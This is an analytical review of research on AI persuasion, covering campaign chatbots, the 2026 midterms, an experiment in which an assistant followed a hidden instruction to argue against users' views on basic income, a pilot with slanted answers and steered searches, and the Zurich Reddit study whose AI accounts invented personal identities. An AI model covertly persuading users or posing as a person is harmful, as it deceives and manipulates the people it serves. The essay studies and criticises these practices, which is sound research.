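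Requiring exposure and paying for attention were evidently not enough to produce large effects on a presidential vote. The advertisements that Chen and colleagues tested raised support for policies by 10 to 19 points under broadly similar conditions. Most of this difference is probably because people hold views of a presidential candidate much more firmly than views of in-state tuition.

The $48 to $74 per persuaded voter therefore applies to policies of this kind. If a conversation shifts a presidential vote by 2 points, as in the American election experiment, the same recruitment costs imply $120 to $184 per vote on the day of the chat. That cost would roughly triple if only a third of the effect lasted until the election. A video that shifted votes by one point in a survey and kept 14 per cent of that effect in practice would cost about $36 per vote. These figures combine results from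 different studies, but a chatbot isn't cheaper than video in any of them unless video loses nearly all its effect.

### What the 2026 midterms can show

Tadepalli cites the results of the November 2026 midterm elections as evidence that AI persuasion has not worked outside studies. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had been changing minds, voters should have swung late to the Republicans, and polls should have partly missed the swing. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

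Most of that money has little to do with the experiments, because the panel studies that found large effects mostly tested conversations. Viewers can't question an AI-generated advertisement, and it may only have replaced one that a film crew would have made. The chatbot texting is the only part of Tadepalli's evidence that bears directly on those studies.

The result also doesn't show how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and campaigns tend to spend more where they are in trouble. Republicans could have gained a point from AI and still lost by five for other reasons. Tadepalli adds that campaigns admitted the advertisements were not very effective, but they had no comparison group and so no good way of knowing.

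Polling errors are an even less sensitive measure. If a chatbot changed voters' minds in September, they would already have told pollsters in October that they had switched sides, so only persuasion after the last polls could make those polls wrong. Polls are also wrong for other reasons, such as when one party's supporters are less willing to answer or more likely to vote.

Above all, the experiments themselves predict an effect too small to see. Suppose a party had texted every voter in a state, 1.7 per cent had replied, and every reply had led to a full conversation:

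| Effect of a conversation on vote choice | Shift across all voters |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 points (American presidential experiment) | 0.03 points |
| 10 points (opponents in Canada and Poland) | 0.17 points |

Even the largest of these shifts would be too small to detect with a four-point polling error, and real campaigns texted far fewer people. Both parties also used chatbots, so some of the effects will have cancelled out. The midterm results are equally consistent with the chatbots persuading nobody and with their persuading people as well as they did in the experiments.

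The election results do count against some stronger claims. If one party had held persuasive conversations with half the electorate, a 10-point effect would have given it 5 points overall, which would be hard to miss. Tadepalli therefore has good reason to reject the idea that access to a superhuman persuader is enough to win an election. The low reply rates are better evidence for this than the election results, because they directly measure how hard it is to get voters to talk to a chatbot.

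Tadepalli gives two reasons for the gap: people's willingness to take part in studies suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and they have agreed in advance to give the AI their attention. The British experiments don't fit the first reason well, since participants who disagreed with the chatbot at the start moved more than average. The second reason fits much better with the fact that 59 per cent of paid Facebook users typed nothing.

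The same distinction applies to Tadepalli's second body of evidence, the covert influence operations that used ChatGPT to write propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed to find an audience, so they aren't evidence of how persuasive their messages would have been to readers.

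## Everyday use: an eight-week experiment with a persuasive assistant

A company could add a paragraph to its assistant's hidden instructions and have it promote a political aim to every existing user by the next day. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how much this would change opinions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant, recruited several thousand American voters to use it for everyday purposes, and told it to argue against some of the users' views on a single policy.

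The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. An assistant can bring it up naturally in conversations about jobs, rent and taxes, and the researchers expected views on it to be easy to change. UBI should therefore be one of the most favorable topics for covert persuasion.

### From 4.97 million invitations to 3,160 users

Between late June and mid-July 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, nearly three quarters of them in California and most of the rest in Florida. About one in 1,100 completed the first survey and enrolled, for a total of 4,423 people. One person in 110 replied to the Wisconsin campaign texts, but answering a text is a much smaller commitment than using an unfamiliar assistant for three months.

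The participants had selected themselves, much as panel members do. Republicans made up 26 per cent of the people invited but 16 per cent of those in the final experiment. Of those invited, 73 per cent had voted in 2024, compared with 83 per cent of the final group.

The assistant had most of the features of a commercial one, including web search, voice conversations and a way to import preferences from another chatbot. It normally ran on DeepSeek V3.2, but users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5, and 28 per cent did at least once. For about four weeks, people used it without any instruction about UBI, while the researchers paid them for tasks and weekly surveys.

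On 5 August, software divided the 3,160 people who were still active into three groups, balanced on their views of UBI, their use of the assistant and their trust in it. For one group of 1,422 people, the assistant had a confidential instruction to argue against each person's view of UBI, or in a random direction if the person was neutral, as a few were. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant. In the final survey, one of these groups (632 people) had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI, and the other, the control group (1,106 people), had a neutral one.

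Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and $10 for the final survey. About 81 per cent of each group answered the survey, so uneven dropout is not a concern.

### How the assistant raised the subject

The confidential instruction told the assistant to wait until a conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It was then to explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it, "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation and had to leave the subject alone if no opening came up.

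The researchers developed the wording by replaying the opening messages of earlier conversations and counting how often the assistant mentioned UBI. With their first draft, the assistant mentioned UBI in 8 of 40 conversations when it supported the policy but only 2 of 40 when it opposed it. After automatic optimization, a test on 100 new messages found rates of 30 per cent when it supported UBI and 23 per cent when it opposed it.

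In everyday use, the assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, a lower rate than in the test messages. Those messages may have included more openings than usual, but the difference is still a reason not to estimate reach from simulated conversations. Exposure also grew slowly until September, when the researchers added a lead story to the assistant's daily news digest and then a set of suggested conversation starters. All three groups saw the same ones, but the researchers had picked them because they created openings for UBI. Without these additions, fewer people would have encountered the argument.

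### The effects of covert and overt persuasion

The final survey asked three questions about UBI, including whether the federal government should pay all adult citizens about $1,500 a month. The researchers averaged the answers into an index on which positive numbers mean movement towards the side the assistant had argued for.

| | Covert, over eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
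| Effect on the index | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on one question, coded as support or no support | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| When the researchers measured it | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the chat |

The covert effect is statistically significant, but the data barely exclude an effect of zero. The researchers had registered a one-sided test, meaning they tested only for movement in the predicted direction, which is a sensible choice for a persuasion experiment. The true effect could also be twice as large as the estimate.

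Although the assistant said little about UBI, its users rated it 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased, compared with the control group. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it. Each of these effects is more than three times as large as the effect on opinion, so a company that tried to persuade users this way might lose more goodwill than it gained in influence.

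However, the users did not report trusting the assistant less, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. They were paid for their conversations, which may have kept them from leaving. An irritated user of a commercial assistant can switch to a competitor the same day, though someone with years of chat history with one assistant may put up with more.

### Why the covert effect was a tenth as large

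The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert instruction, partly because many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. The assistant mentioned UBI to about 60 per cent of the covert group in at least one conversation, but it didn't always argue its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had heard at least one such argument by 51 percentage points.

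Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect among the exposed, 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.068 SD after rounding. The gap then splits into two factors:

*total gap: 0.358 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 10.5*

*limited reach: 1 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2*

*weaker effect on those reached: 0.358 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 5.3*

Limited reach therefore explains a factor of about two in the gap between the overt and covert effects, and the weaker effect on the people reached explains a factor of about five. A forecaster who corrected the overt result only for the share of people who heard the covert argument would have predicted an average effect of about 0.18 SD in the covert group, five times the actual effect.

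The factor of five is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the effect on exposed participants runs from zero to 0.136 SD. The overt chat could therefore have been as little as 2.6 times as effective, and because the interval includes zero, the ratio has no upper limit. The calculation also assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If vaguer mentions of UBI also changed opinions, the exposed group was larger than estimated and the effect on each person smaller.

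Reach also depended on how readily the assistant brought up UBI. In a later analysis, Velez and colleagues used a classifier to find conversations in which the user's messages could have led the assistant to raise UBI. There were about 18 per person, and in the covert group the assistant mentioned UBI in 11 per cent of them. By this broad measure, it left most of its opportunities unused. This no longer holds if only conversations about economic problems (1.8 per cent of the total) and everyday money and work (4.5 per cent) count as opportunities. A company willing to be more intrusive could certainly increase reach, but these figures don't show by how much.

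### Short asides, old asides and polite answers

The most obvious difference between the two treatments is length. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. If persuasion increased in proportion to length, 54 words would have an effect of about 0.09 SD, well within the interval for the effect among exposed participants.

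But people who saw the covert argument saw it in an average of 2.7 conversations, or roughly 150 words over the eight weeks. That is about 70 per cent of the overt total, but the effect was only a fifth as large. The word counts somewhat understate the difference in exposure, since an overt chat will also contain arguments in sentences that don't name UBI. Still, a point made in passing while somebody is drafting a budget probably persuades less per word than the same point in a conversation about UBI.

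Some of the asides were also weeks old by the time of the survey, whereas people answered the questions about the overt chat within minutes of it. To check whether the effect faded, the researchers looked at the 24 per cent of respondents who had given the assistant an opening in the last 24 hours. The average effect in this group was 0.099 SD, and the effect among the exposed was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for the full sample. When they included everyone with an opening in the last week, it fell to 0.087 SD.

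This pattern may not show that the effect fades, although it looks like it does, because an opening only gave the assistant a chance to bring up UBI. If the assistant mentioned UBI in only about a tenth of conversations with an opening, most of these people may have heard nothing about it that day. People who had talked about money the day before may also differ from everyone else, for example by using the assistant more. The researchers say the analysis was unplanned and warn against treating its estimates as causal.

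Any effect would also have had limited time to fade, because so much of the exposure came after the new features appeared in September. The overt effect may also have faded, but nobody knows how much of it lasted, because the researchers dropped a second survey planned for four weeks later when the covert effect proved so small. If the overt effect faded as quickly as in the British policy experiments, where 36 per cent remained after a month, it would have dropped to 0.13 SD, or about four times the covert effect instead of ten. An assistant in constant use can also keep renewing its effect, unlike a single conversation.

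Demand effects probably widened the gap as well. Participants rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD higher than the neutral one on trying to persuade them, and then answered the same three questions they had answered just before the chat, so anyone who wanted to please the researchers could tell how to answer. Users who had come across two sentences about UBI in August had much less indication of what the researchers wanted. The earlier tests suggest that up to a third of the overt effect could be politeness. If it was a third, the real effect was 0.24 SD and the gap shrinks from a factor of five to 3.5.

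More exposure to the covert argument did not lead to a larger effect. The researchers replayed each user's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to make the argument. The third of users with the most predicted chances had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded.

That result is weak evidence against covert persuasion. When participants are split into similar thirds by how many openings they had given before the experiment, the share who heard the argument at least once differs by only about 24 percentage points between thirds. With an effect of 0.068 SD per exposed person, the expected difference in opinion is 0.016 SD. The margin of error for comparing one third of this sample with another is several times as large, so the comparison could not have detected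 that difference.

### A covert pilot with a larger effect

The UBI instruction had a small effect, but other hidden instructions can have larger ones. In late July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested another instruction on all 4,423 people who had enrolled. It applied only when a user brought up social media. For a random half of users, the assistant then argued that social media is good for mental health, left out the harms and steered web searches towards favourable studies. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. Neither version of the assistant revealed its instructions.

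While the instructions were active, the one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. This average includes everyone assigned to the one-sided version, even people who never mentioned social media. It is five times the effect of the UBI instruction and nearly half that of the overt chat. If only half of the users raised the subject, the effect on them would have been about 0.34 SD, almost the same as in the overt chat.

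The pilot wasn't preregistered. Its comparison group used a balanced assistant that described the harms of social media as well as the benefits, so some of the difference may come from that assistant making people more worried. The largest changes were indeed on statements about harm, such as whether scientists agree that social media is bad for mental health.

Even so, the pilot is closer than the main experiment to a common kind of everyday use, in which the user raises a subject and the assistant gives a full-length, slanted answer. The UBI assistant had to insert its argument into a conversation about something else and then drop it. Forecasts of the effect of slanted answers to users' own questions should therefore start above 0.034 SD.

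The effect faded to 0.10 SD three weeks later, 0.06 to 0.08 SD between the fifth and eighth weeks, and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks. The last figure could be due to chance. Users stayed on the same platform, but the assistant no longer argued for the position.

### The same overt argument on Prolific and among voters

Before the launch, the researchers had tested overt conversations about UBI on 1,000 Prolific members. These conversations moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. Among the registered voters, the overt chat moved opinion by 0.36 SD. The Prolific results would therefore have overestimated the effect on these voters by a factor of 1.6 with DeepSeek and 2.3 with Claude.

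This comparison is valuable because few studies have tested persuasive chats on the same topic with both a paid panel and people recruited another way. Its result fits Chen and colleagues' impression that Prolific participants are unusually persuadable or engaged, though other things differed besides the sample.

The voters had answered questions about UBI repeatedly for weeks, so they may have settled on an answer or wanted to be consistent. They had also used an experimental assistant for three months and had consented to a study that might show them persuasive information. The chats took place months apart, and the model matters, since Claude's effect on Prolific was almost one and a half times DeepSeek's. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary within a sample, so the same shift on the original scale equals more SDs in a less divided group.

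The gap is also uncertain because the DeepSeek estimate from Prolific has a margin of error of about 0.19 SD. The true difference from the voters could be anything from almost nothing to about 0.4 SD. The difference from Claude is too large to be chance, but it combines the effects of the sample and the model.

The voters were also paid volunteers who had already stayed in the study for weeks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how an overt chat would affect the 4.97 million people on the original mailing list, nearly all of whom ignored the invitation.

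The effect fell from 0.56–0.82 SD in the Prolific pilot to 0.034 SD in everyday covert use, a factor of 16 to 24. Nearly all of this drop comes from changes in what the chatbot did and how often it did it. The switch from panel members to voters accounts for a factor of about two at most.

### Features that could bias the experiment

Several features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. Participants had a financial incentive to talk to the assistant, and the suggested topics steered them towards the economy. UBI also comes up far more naturally than most political issues. Only 0.04 per cent of the conversations were about abortion, 0.3 per cent about immigration and 0.7 per cent about the war in Iran. An assistant that argued about abortion only when users raised it would therefore hardly ever do so.

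People's views on those subjects would also be harder to change. UBI doesn't divide the parties neatly, since politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarized issues and in prominent elections, and other experiments have indeed found small effects on presidential votes.

Other features of the experiment probably led it to underestimate the effect. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and did not train the model to be persuasive, as a determined company could. The consent form also warned participants that they might encounter persuasion. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, general warnings reduced opinion change by nearly half, although those participants read the warning just before the chat rather than weeks earlier.

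Payment could have increased or reduced the assistant's influence. It led people to have more conversations, roughly 64 each over the eight weeks, which gave the assistant more chances to persuade them. But someone who asks for a soup recipe just to reach the tenth conversation of the week may not read a remark about taxes closely.

### Familiar and personalised assistants

Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before it began to argue with them, whereas many people have used ChatGPT for years. Chen and colleagues expected trust and attachment to make such familiar assistants more persuasive. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was larger among people who trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 SD) than among those who didn't (0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

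*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied how people's attitudes to an assistant change with repeated use. In the study, 992 Prolific members talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the user's answers to a long personal questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user.

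In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. Personalisation did little to speed this up, and closeness rose by about the same amount in every group. At first, people were less inclined to take advice from the two personalised chatbots, perhaps because they found the personalisation intrusive, though the group with the questionnaire largely caught up. The small effect of personalisation matches the British experiments, where tailoring arguments to the participant added less than half a point.

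The evidence that familiarity itself raises influence is weaker than it looks. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot every day, so there is no comparison group to show how the ratings would have changed without repeated use. The ratings may have changed because the topics changed daily or because people became more comfortable with the survey. Akbulut and colleagues also analysed only people who completed all five sessions, excluding about a tenth of those who started.

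Afterwards, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking other people. If that continued over months, an assistant could become more influential because its users would consult fewer people who might contradict it. But five days of relationship advice can't show whether the change would continue, or whether someone who follows a chatbot's relationship advice would also adopt its views on taxes.

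### How often people talk politics with an assistant

An assistant has the best opportunity to influence users when they raise politics first. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, and 0.51 per cent were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 per cent, which would be some 25 conversations.

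About 0.7 per cent of conversations with the experimental assistant were about the midterms. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a Free Systems analysis of other Claude data, found that about half a per cent of American conversations in April and May were about politics and public records. This is much lower than 5.75 per cent because it counts only conversations filed under that topic, not all those that touch on politics. About 3 per cent of the conversations filed under the topic ended in advice or a recommendation. That is about 0.015 per cent of all American conversations, close to Anthropic's figure for voting advice.

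Velez and colleagues cite the September figures as evidence that political conversations are rare. They are a small share of all conversations, but a forecast needs the share of people who have them. In the experiment, the assistant mentioned UBI in only 3.4 per cent of conversations but still reached 60 per cent of its users in eight weeks. At the September rate, a user with 64 conversations over that time would have an average of 0.33 about elections. If such conversations were spread evenly across users, about 28 per cent of users would have at least one. The true share is probably lower, because some people talk about politics a lot and others never do.

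The September figures also don't apply to the days when voters make up their minds. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20 per cent. The general election had a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Since the effect of a conversation fades within weeks, an increase just before people vote matters more than the yearly average.

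Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But users were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures. Persuasion tends to work best in these contests, as in the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs. So an everyday assistant, unlike a campaign chatbot, may reach the voters who are easiest to persuade, because they ask it for help.

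The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and asked Claude for progressive voter guides and strategic options. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. None of the experiments measured this kind of influence, where nobody has told the chatbot to persuade and the user is asking for an answer to act on.

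### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk AI poses to democracies", because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Their results strongly support this for one scenario, in which a company quietly adds a mild political instruction to a general assistant. A forecast based on the overt effect would have been wrong by a factor of ten, even with the same people and the same issue.

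For other scenarios, the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment compares a long argument with a passing remark, not the same treatment in two settings. Everyone who had the overt chat had it inside a survey, so it is still unknown how far voters would move if they chose to have that conversation at home. The social media pilot suggests that slanted answers to users' own questions can have a considerable effect.

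The covert effect also looks more substantial when compared with what campaigns achieve. It averaged 1 percentage point across everyone assigned to the covert assistant, including those who never encountered the argument. Chen and colleagues' estimates imply an average of about 0.044 points across everyone who sees an invitation to a campaign chatbot. The assistant's effect is about twenty times as large, though the two figures concern different policies and the campaign figure allows for five weeks of fading. An assistant already has its users' attention, which Simon considers hard to get. For every million users, 1 percentage point is 10,000 people, though on a subject like UBI most of those people would still vote as before.

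Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Their stronger argument is that a company would struggle to increase them without getting caught. When they generated overtly persuasive replies to 437 messages from the covert conversations, a model trained to predict users' preferences scored them 0.41 SD lower than the covert replies. Outsiders could also detect a hidden instruction by sending an assistant the same questions every week and checking whether its answers became more political. A company would risk its reputation for a shift of about a point, unless it saved the instruction for the last few days before a vote, when users ask more political questions and auditors have less time to notice.

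## Reddit: an experiment on people who did not know

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the users of that experimental assistant, had not agreed to take part in a study. The team used Reddit accounts to pose as ordinary users and post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, one of the site's thousands of discussion forums.

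The forum has almost four million users, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author who reconsiders because of a reply gives it a public award called a "delta". The team used deltas to measure persuasion.

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. After protests, the team decided not to publish its results. It withdrew public access to its short anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), but the news site Retraction Watch kept a copy. Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 1,532 of them on 1,515 threads, while the moderators put the total at about 1,700. The released comments don't show which version of the AI wrote them, so outsiders can't use them to recalculate the draft's results.

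### How the AI wrote its comments

Software first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which will have excluded many arguments about current politics. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. These two versions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The "community aligned" version used only GPT-4o, with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

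For each post, the AI drafted 16 replies and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply before it was posted. The median comment had 226 words, and the accounts hardly ever commented twice on the same thread. The comments were therefore more like the 200-word messages in the British studies than like a conversation with a chatbot.

Many comments included invented personal histories. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience of trauma. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter.

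### Deltas for the AI and for people

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the team kept the 478 that were still on the forum. The table shows how often the comments earned a delta and where each version's rate would rank among the forum's regular commenters and its experts. Regular commenters had made at least 30 comments in the previous year, and experts were regulars who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

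| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regulars | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
| People | 3% | 2–3% | – | – |

The comparisons between versions of the AI are the most reliable because the team randomly assigned posts to them. Personal information added about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and its effect was equally small in the British experiments.

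The comparison with people is weaker because the team did not randomise whether a person or an AI replied. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, while the AI submitted the best of 16 candidate replies. But careless human replies can't explain the whole gap, because the generic and personalised versions also beat nearly all the experts. The draft reports that the gap remained after the team accounted for how quickly each comment appeared.

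Discarding more than half the posts could also have inflated the AI's rates, if people who lose interest in a debate tend to delete their post without awarding a delta. If the three groups were similar in size, about 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. Even if none of the 583 discarded posts had produced one, the rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6 per cent, more than twice the human rate.

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that some post authors may have been bots. This would affect the AI's lead only if bots gave deltas to AI-written comments more readily than people do. Nobody knows whether they do, or how many post authors were bots.

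### People who ask for an argument

The design avoids several problems of paid panels. The Reddit posters received no payment for reading the comments and no reward for answering. They had chosen the topic themselves and could ignore any reply. They also couldn't have been trying to please a researcher, because they didn't know a researcher was involved.

The posters may still have wanted to please the forum. Someone who invites challenges and then concedes nothing can look stubborn, and a delta is a polite way to thank a stranger for a long reply. A delta can also be given for a very small change of mind. In an exchange reproduced in the draft, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gives a delta to a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, which doesn't show that the poster gave up the idea. A delta therefore can't be converted into points on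 a 0–100 scale, and the team had no follow-up survey to check whether the changes lasted.

The forum also attracts unusual people. *Change My View?* (2026), an analysis of older discussions there, notes that its users are self-selected for good-faith debate and that polarizing political topics are underrepresented. Hovland thought that people who choose what to read, on issues they care about, would be hard to persuade. People who post their views on r/ChangeMyView fit that description, but they have already admitted they might be wrong, which probably makes them much easier to persuade than someone who posts the same opinion elsewhere.

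The experiment also lacked a group of posts without AI comments. Suppose an AI points out a flaw in a poster's argument and earns a delta, but a person would have pointed out the same flaw an hour later. The AI gets the credit, although the poster would have changed their mind anyway. To measure the AI's contribution, the team could have left a random half of the posts alone and compared how many posters in each half gave a delta to anybody.

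For these reasons, the 17 or 18 per cent can't be used to forecast a shift in a population. The experiment covers only the choosers in the formula for choosers and avoiders, and it doesn't estimate how many people would choose to have their views challenged. It also leaves out everyone who read the comments other than the post's author. There may have been many of them, since the comments earned the accounts more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

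The result is still useful evidence that AI can persuade people who aren't paid to read what it writes, at least when they are looking for arguments. The AI earned deltas several times as often as people did. Posters' willingness to award deltas can't by itself explain that gap, because all the comments competed for them from the same kind of poster.

It is unknown how much of that depended on the false identities, because the team didn't randomize them. An account that claims to have worked with abuse victims can offer personal experience as evidence, which an honest chatbot can't. The result therefore applies better to a covert influence operation than to an assistant that people know to be an AI. A covert operation would also have to keep its accounts open. The draft reports that users never suspected the comments were AI-written, but Reddit, for one reason or another, hid the posts of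 21 of the team's 34 accounts within two weeks, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

### Whether laboratory studies bring out too little

Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, uses the Reddit case to argue that experiments may "under-elicit" persuasion, meaning that they don't bring out a model's full ability to persuade. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that its models wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile compared with human arguments. In the live experiment, which Linch says also used GPT-4o, the AI reached the 98th percentile.

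The two percentiles measure different things, because OpenAI's contractors rated single arguments while the Zurich team ranked people by how often their comments earned deltas. Everyone makes some good arguments and some bad ones, so people's averages differ much less than single arguments do. Suppose argument quality follows a bell curve and a quarter of its variation comes from differences between commenters. Someone whose 30 comments were all at the 78th percentile of arguments would then be at about the 93rd percentile of commenters. The difference in ranking method could therefore produce most of the gap between 78 and 98, even if the model argued equally well in both settings.

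Deltas are also so rare that a commenter can rank high with a modest rate. At the average human rate, 30 comments earn less than one delta. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) reports that 91.3 per cent of users in forum data from 2013 to 2015 had received none. Many of them, though, will have commented only a few times.

The systems also differed. The versions that reached the 98th and 99th percentiles combined three companies' models. The only version that wrote its comments with GPT-4o alone reached the 88th percentile, or the 75th among experts, even with its extra training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the same model was more persuasive outside the laboratory.

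A weaker form of Linch's broader point still holds. Choosing the best of 16 drafts gets more out of a model, and a test of single answers would not measure that benefit. But researchers can also get more out of a model in a laboratory, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in Britain by picking the most promising combinations of model, training and instructions. How much a study gets out of a model depends on its designers' effort, which varies greatly among panel studies.

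Linch also argues that an unethical experiment is in some ways more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie. This is a fair objection to predicting their success from studies of honest chatbots. But lying may not add much. In the British experiments, chatbots told to fabricate evidence persuaded no better than those given ordinary instructions to use information. Invented life stories might work better than invented statistics, but testing this would require randomly assigning some accounts not to use them.

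Linch estimates that AI's current persuasive ability is somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional, which is lower than laboratory experiments alone would suggest. Linch bases this estimate mainly on the lack of visible effects in the world.

### The dispute over consent

In an announcement that Ho quotes, the moderators told the forum they would have refused permission if the team had asked. Their rules ban undisclosed AI comments, and they regard the forum as a place for people to talk to people. They also objected that the study "demonstrates nothing new" beyond what less intrusive research had shown, according to NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage*. OpenAI, for example, had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong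 on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

Researchers also criticized the experiment harshly. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls it one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if its users no longer trust that they are talking to people. Such a loss of trust would also harm users who never received one of the comments.

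The team replied that asking for consent would have made the study unrealistic, because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and malicious users of AI wouldn't warn anybody. It added that a researcher had read every comment before it was posted, but that review let through the invented rape survivor. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the model that profiled users, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

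The draft claims that a University of Zurich ethics committee approved the study. According to the university, the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the team didn't follow the parts about informing participants and obeying the rules. Alpert and Adams add that the team never sought approval for personalising the comments, a step it introduced after the review.

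When the moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but described the risks as minimal and the insights as too important to suppress. It later promised stricter reviews and an investigation. It also distanced itself from the project, telling Swissinfo for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. The team at first defended its decisions but eventually offered a "full and deeply felt apology".

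The team was right that awareness changes the result, as Orchinik and Rand's experiments with warnings showed. But people can consent to a study without knowing which message is part of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants gave informed consent but weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The users in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* agreed to possible persuasion without knowing its subject. Both designs lose some realism. The Reddit experiment was more realistic, but it had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much the AI had changed opinions. The secrecy therefore produced less knowledge than the team implied in its defence.

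### Field studies with consent

Some researchers have since looked for ways to run experiments on a real platform without involving its other users. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites the r/ChangeMyView case as a reason for building a browser extension that changes Reddit pages only for people who have joined a study. The extension replaces posts and comments with the researchers' versions and intercepts participants' votes and replies so they never reach Reddit.

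In a test by Mao and colleagues, 219 Prolific members found altered posts about as natural as real ones, even when the researchers had warned them of possible changes. The test could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more, and it measured whether pages looked normal, not whether arguments persuaded anyone. Participants were also paid and opened links that the researchers had chosen. Reddit users couldn't reply to them, so this kind of experiment can't reproduce a debate that develops over several hours.

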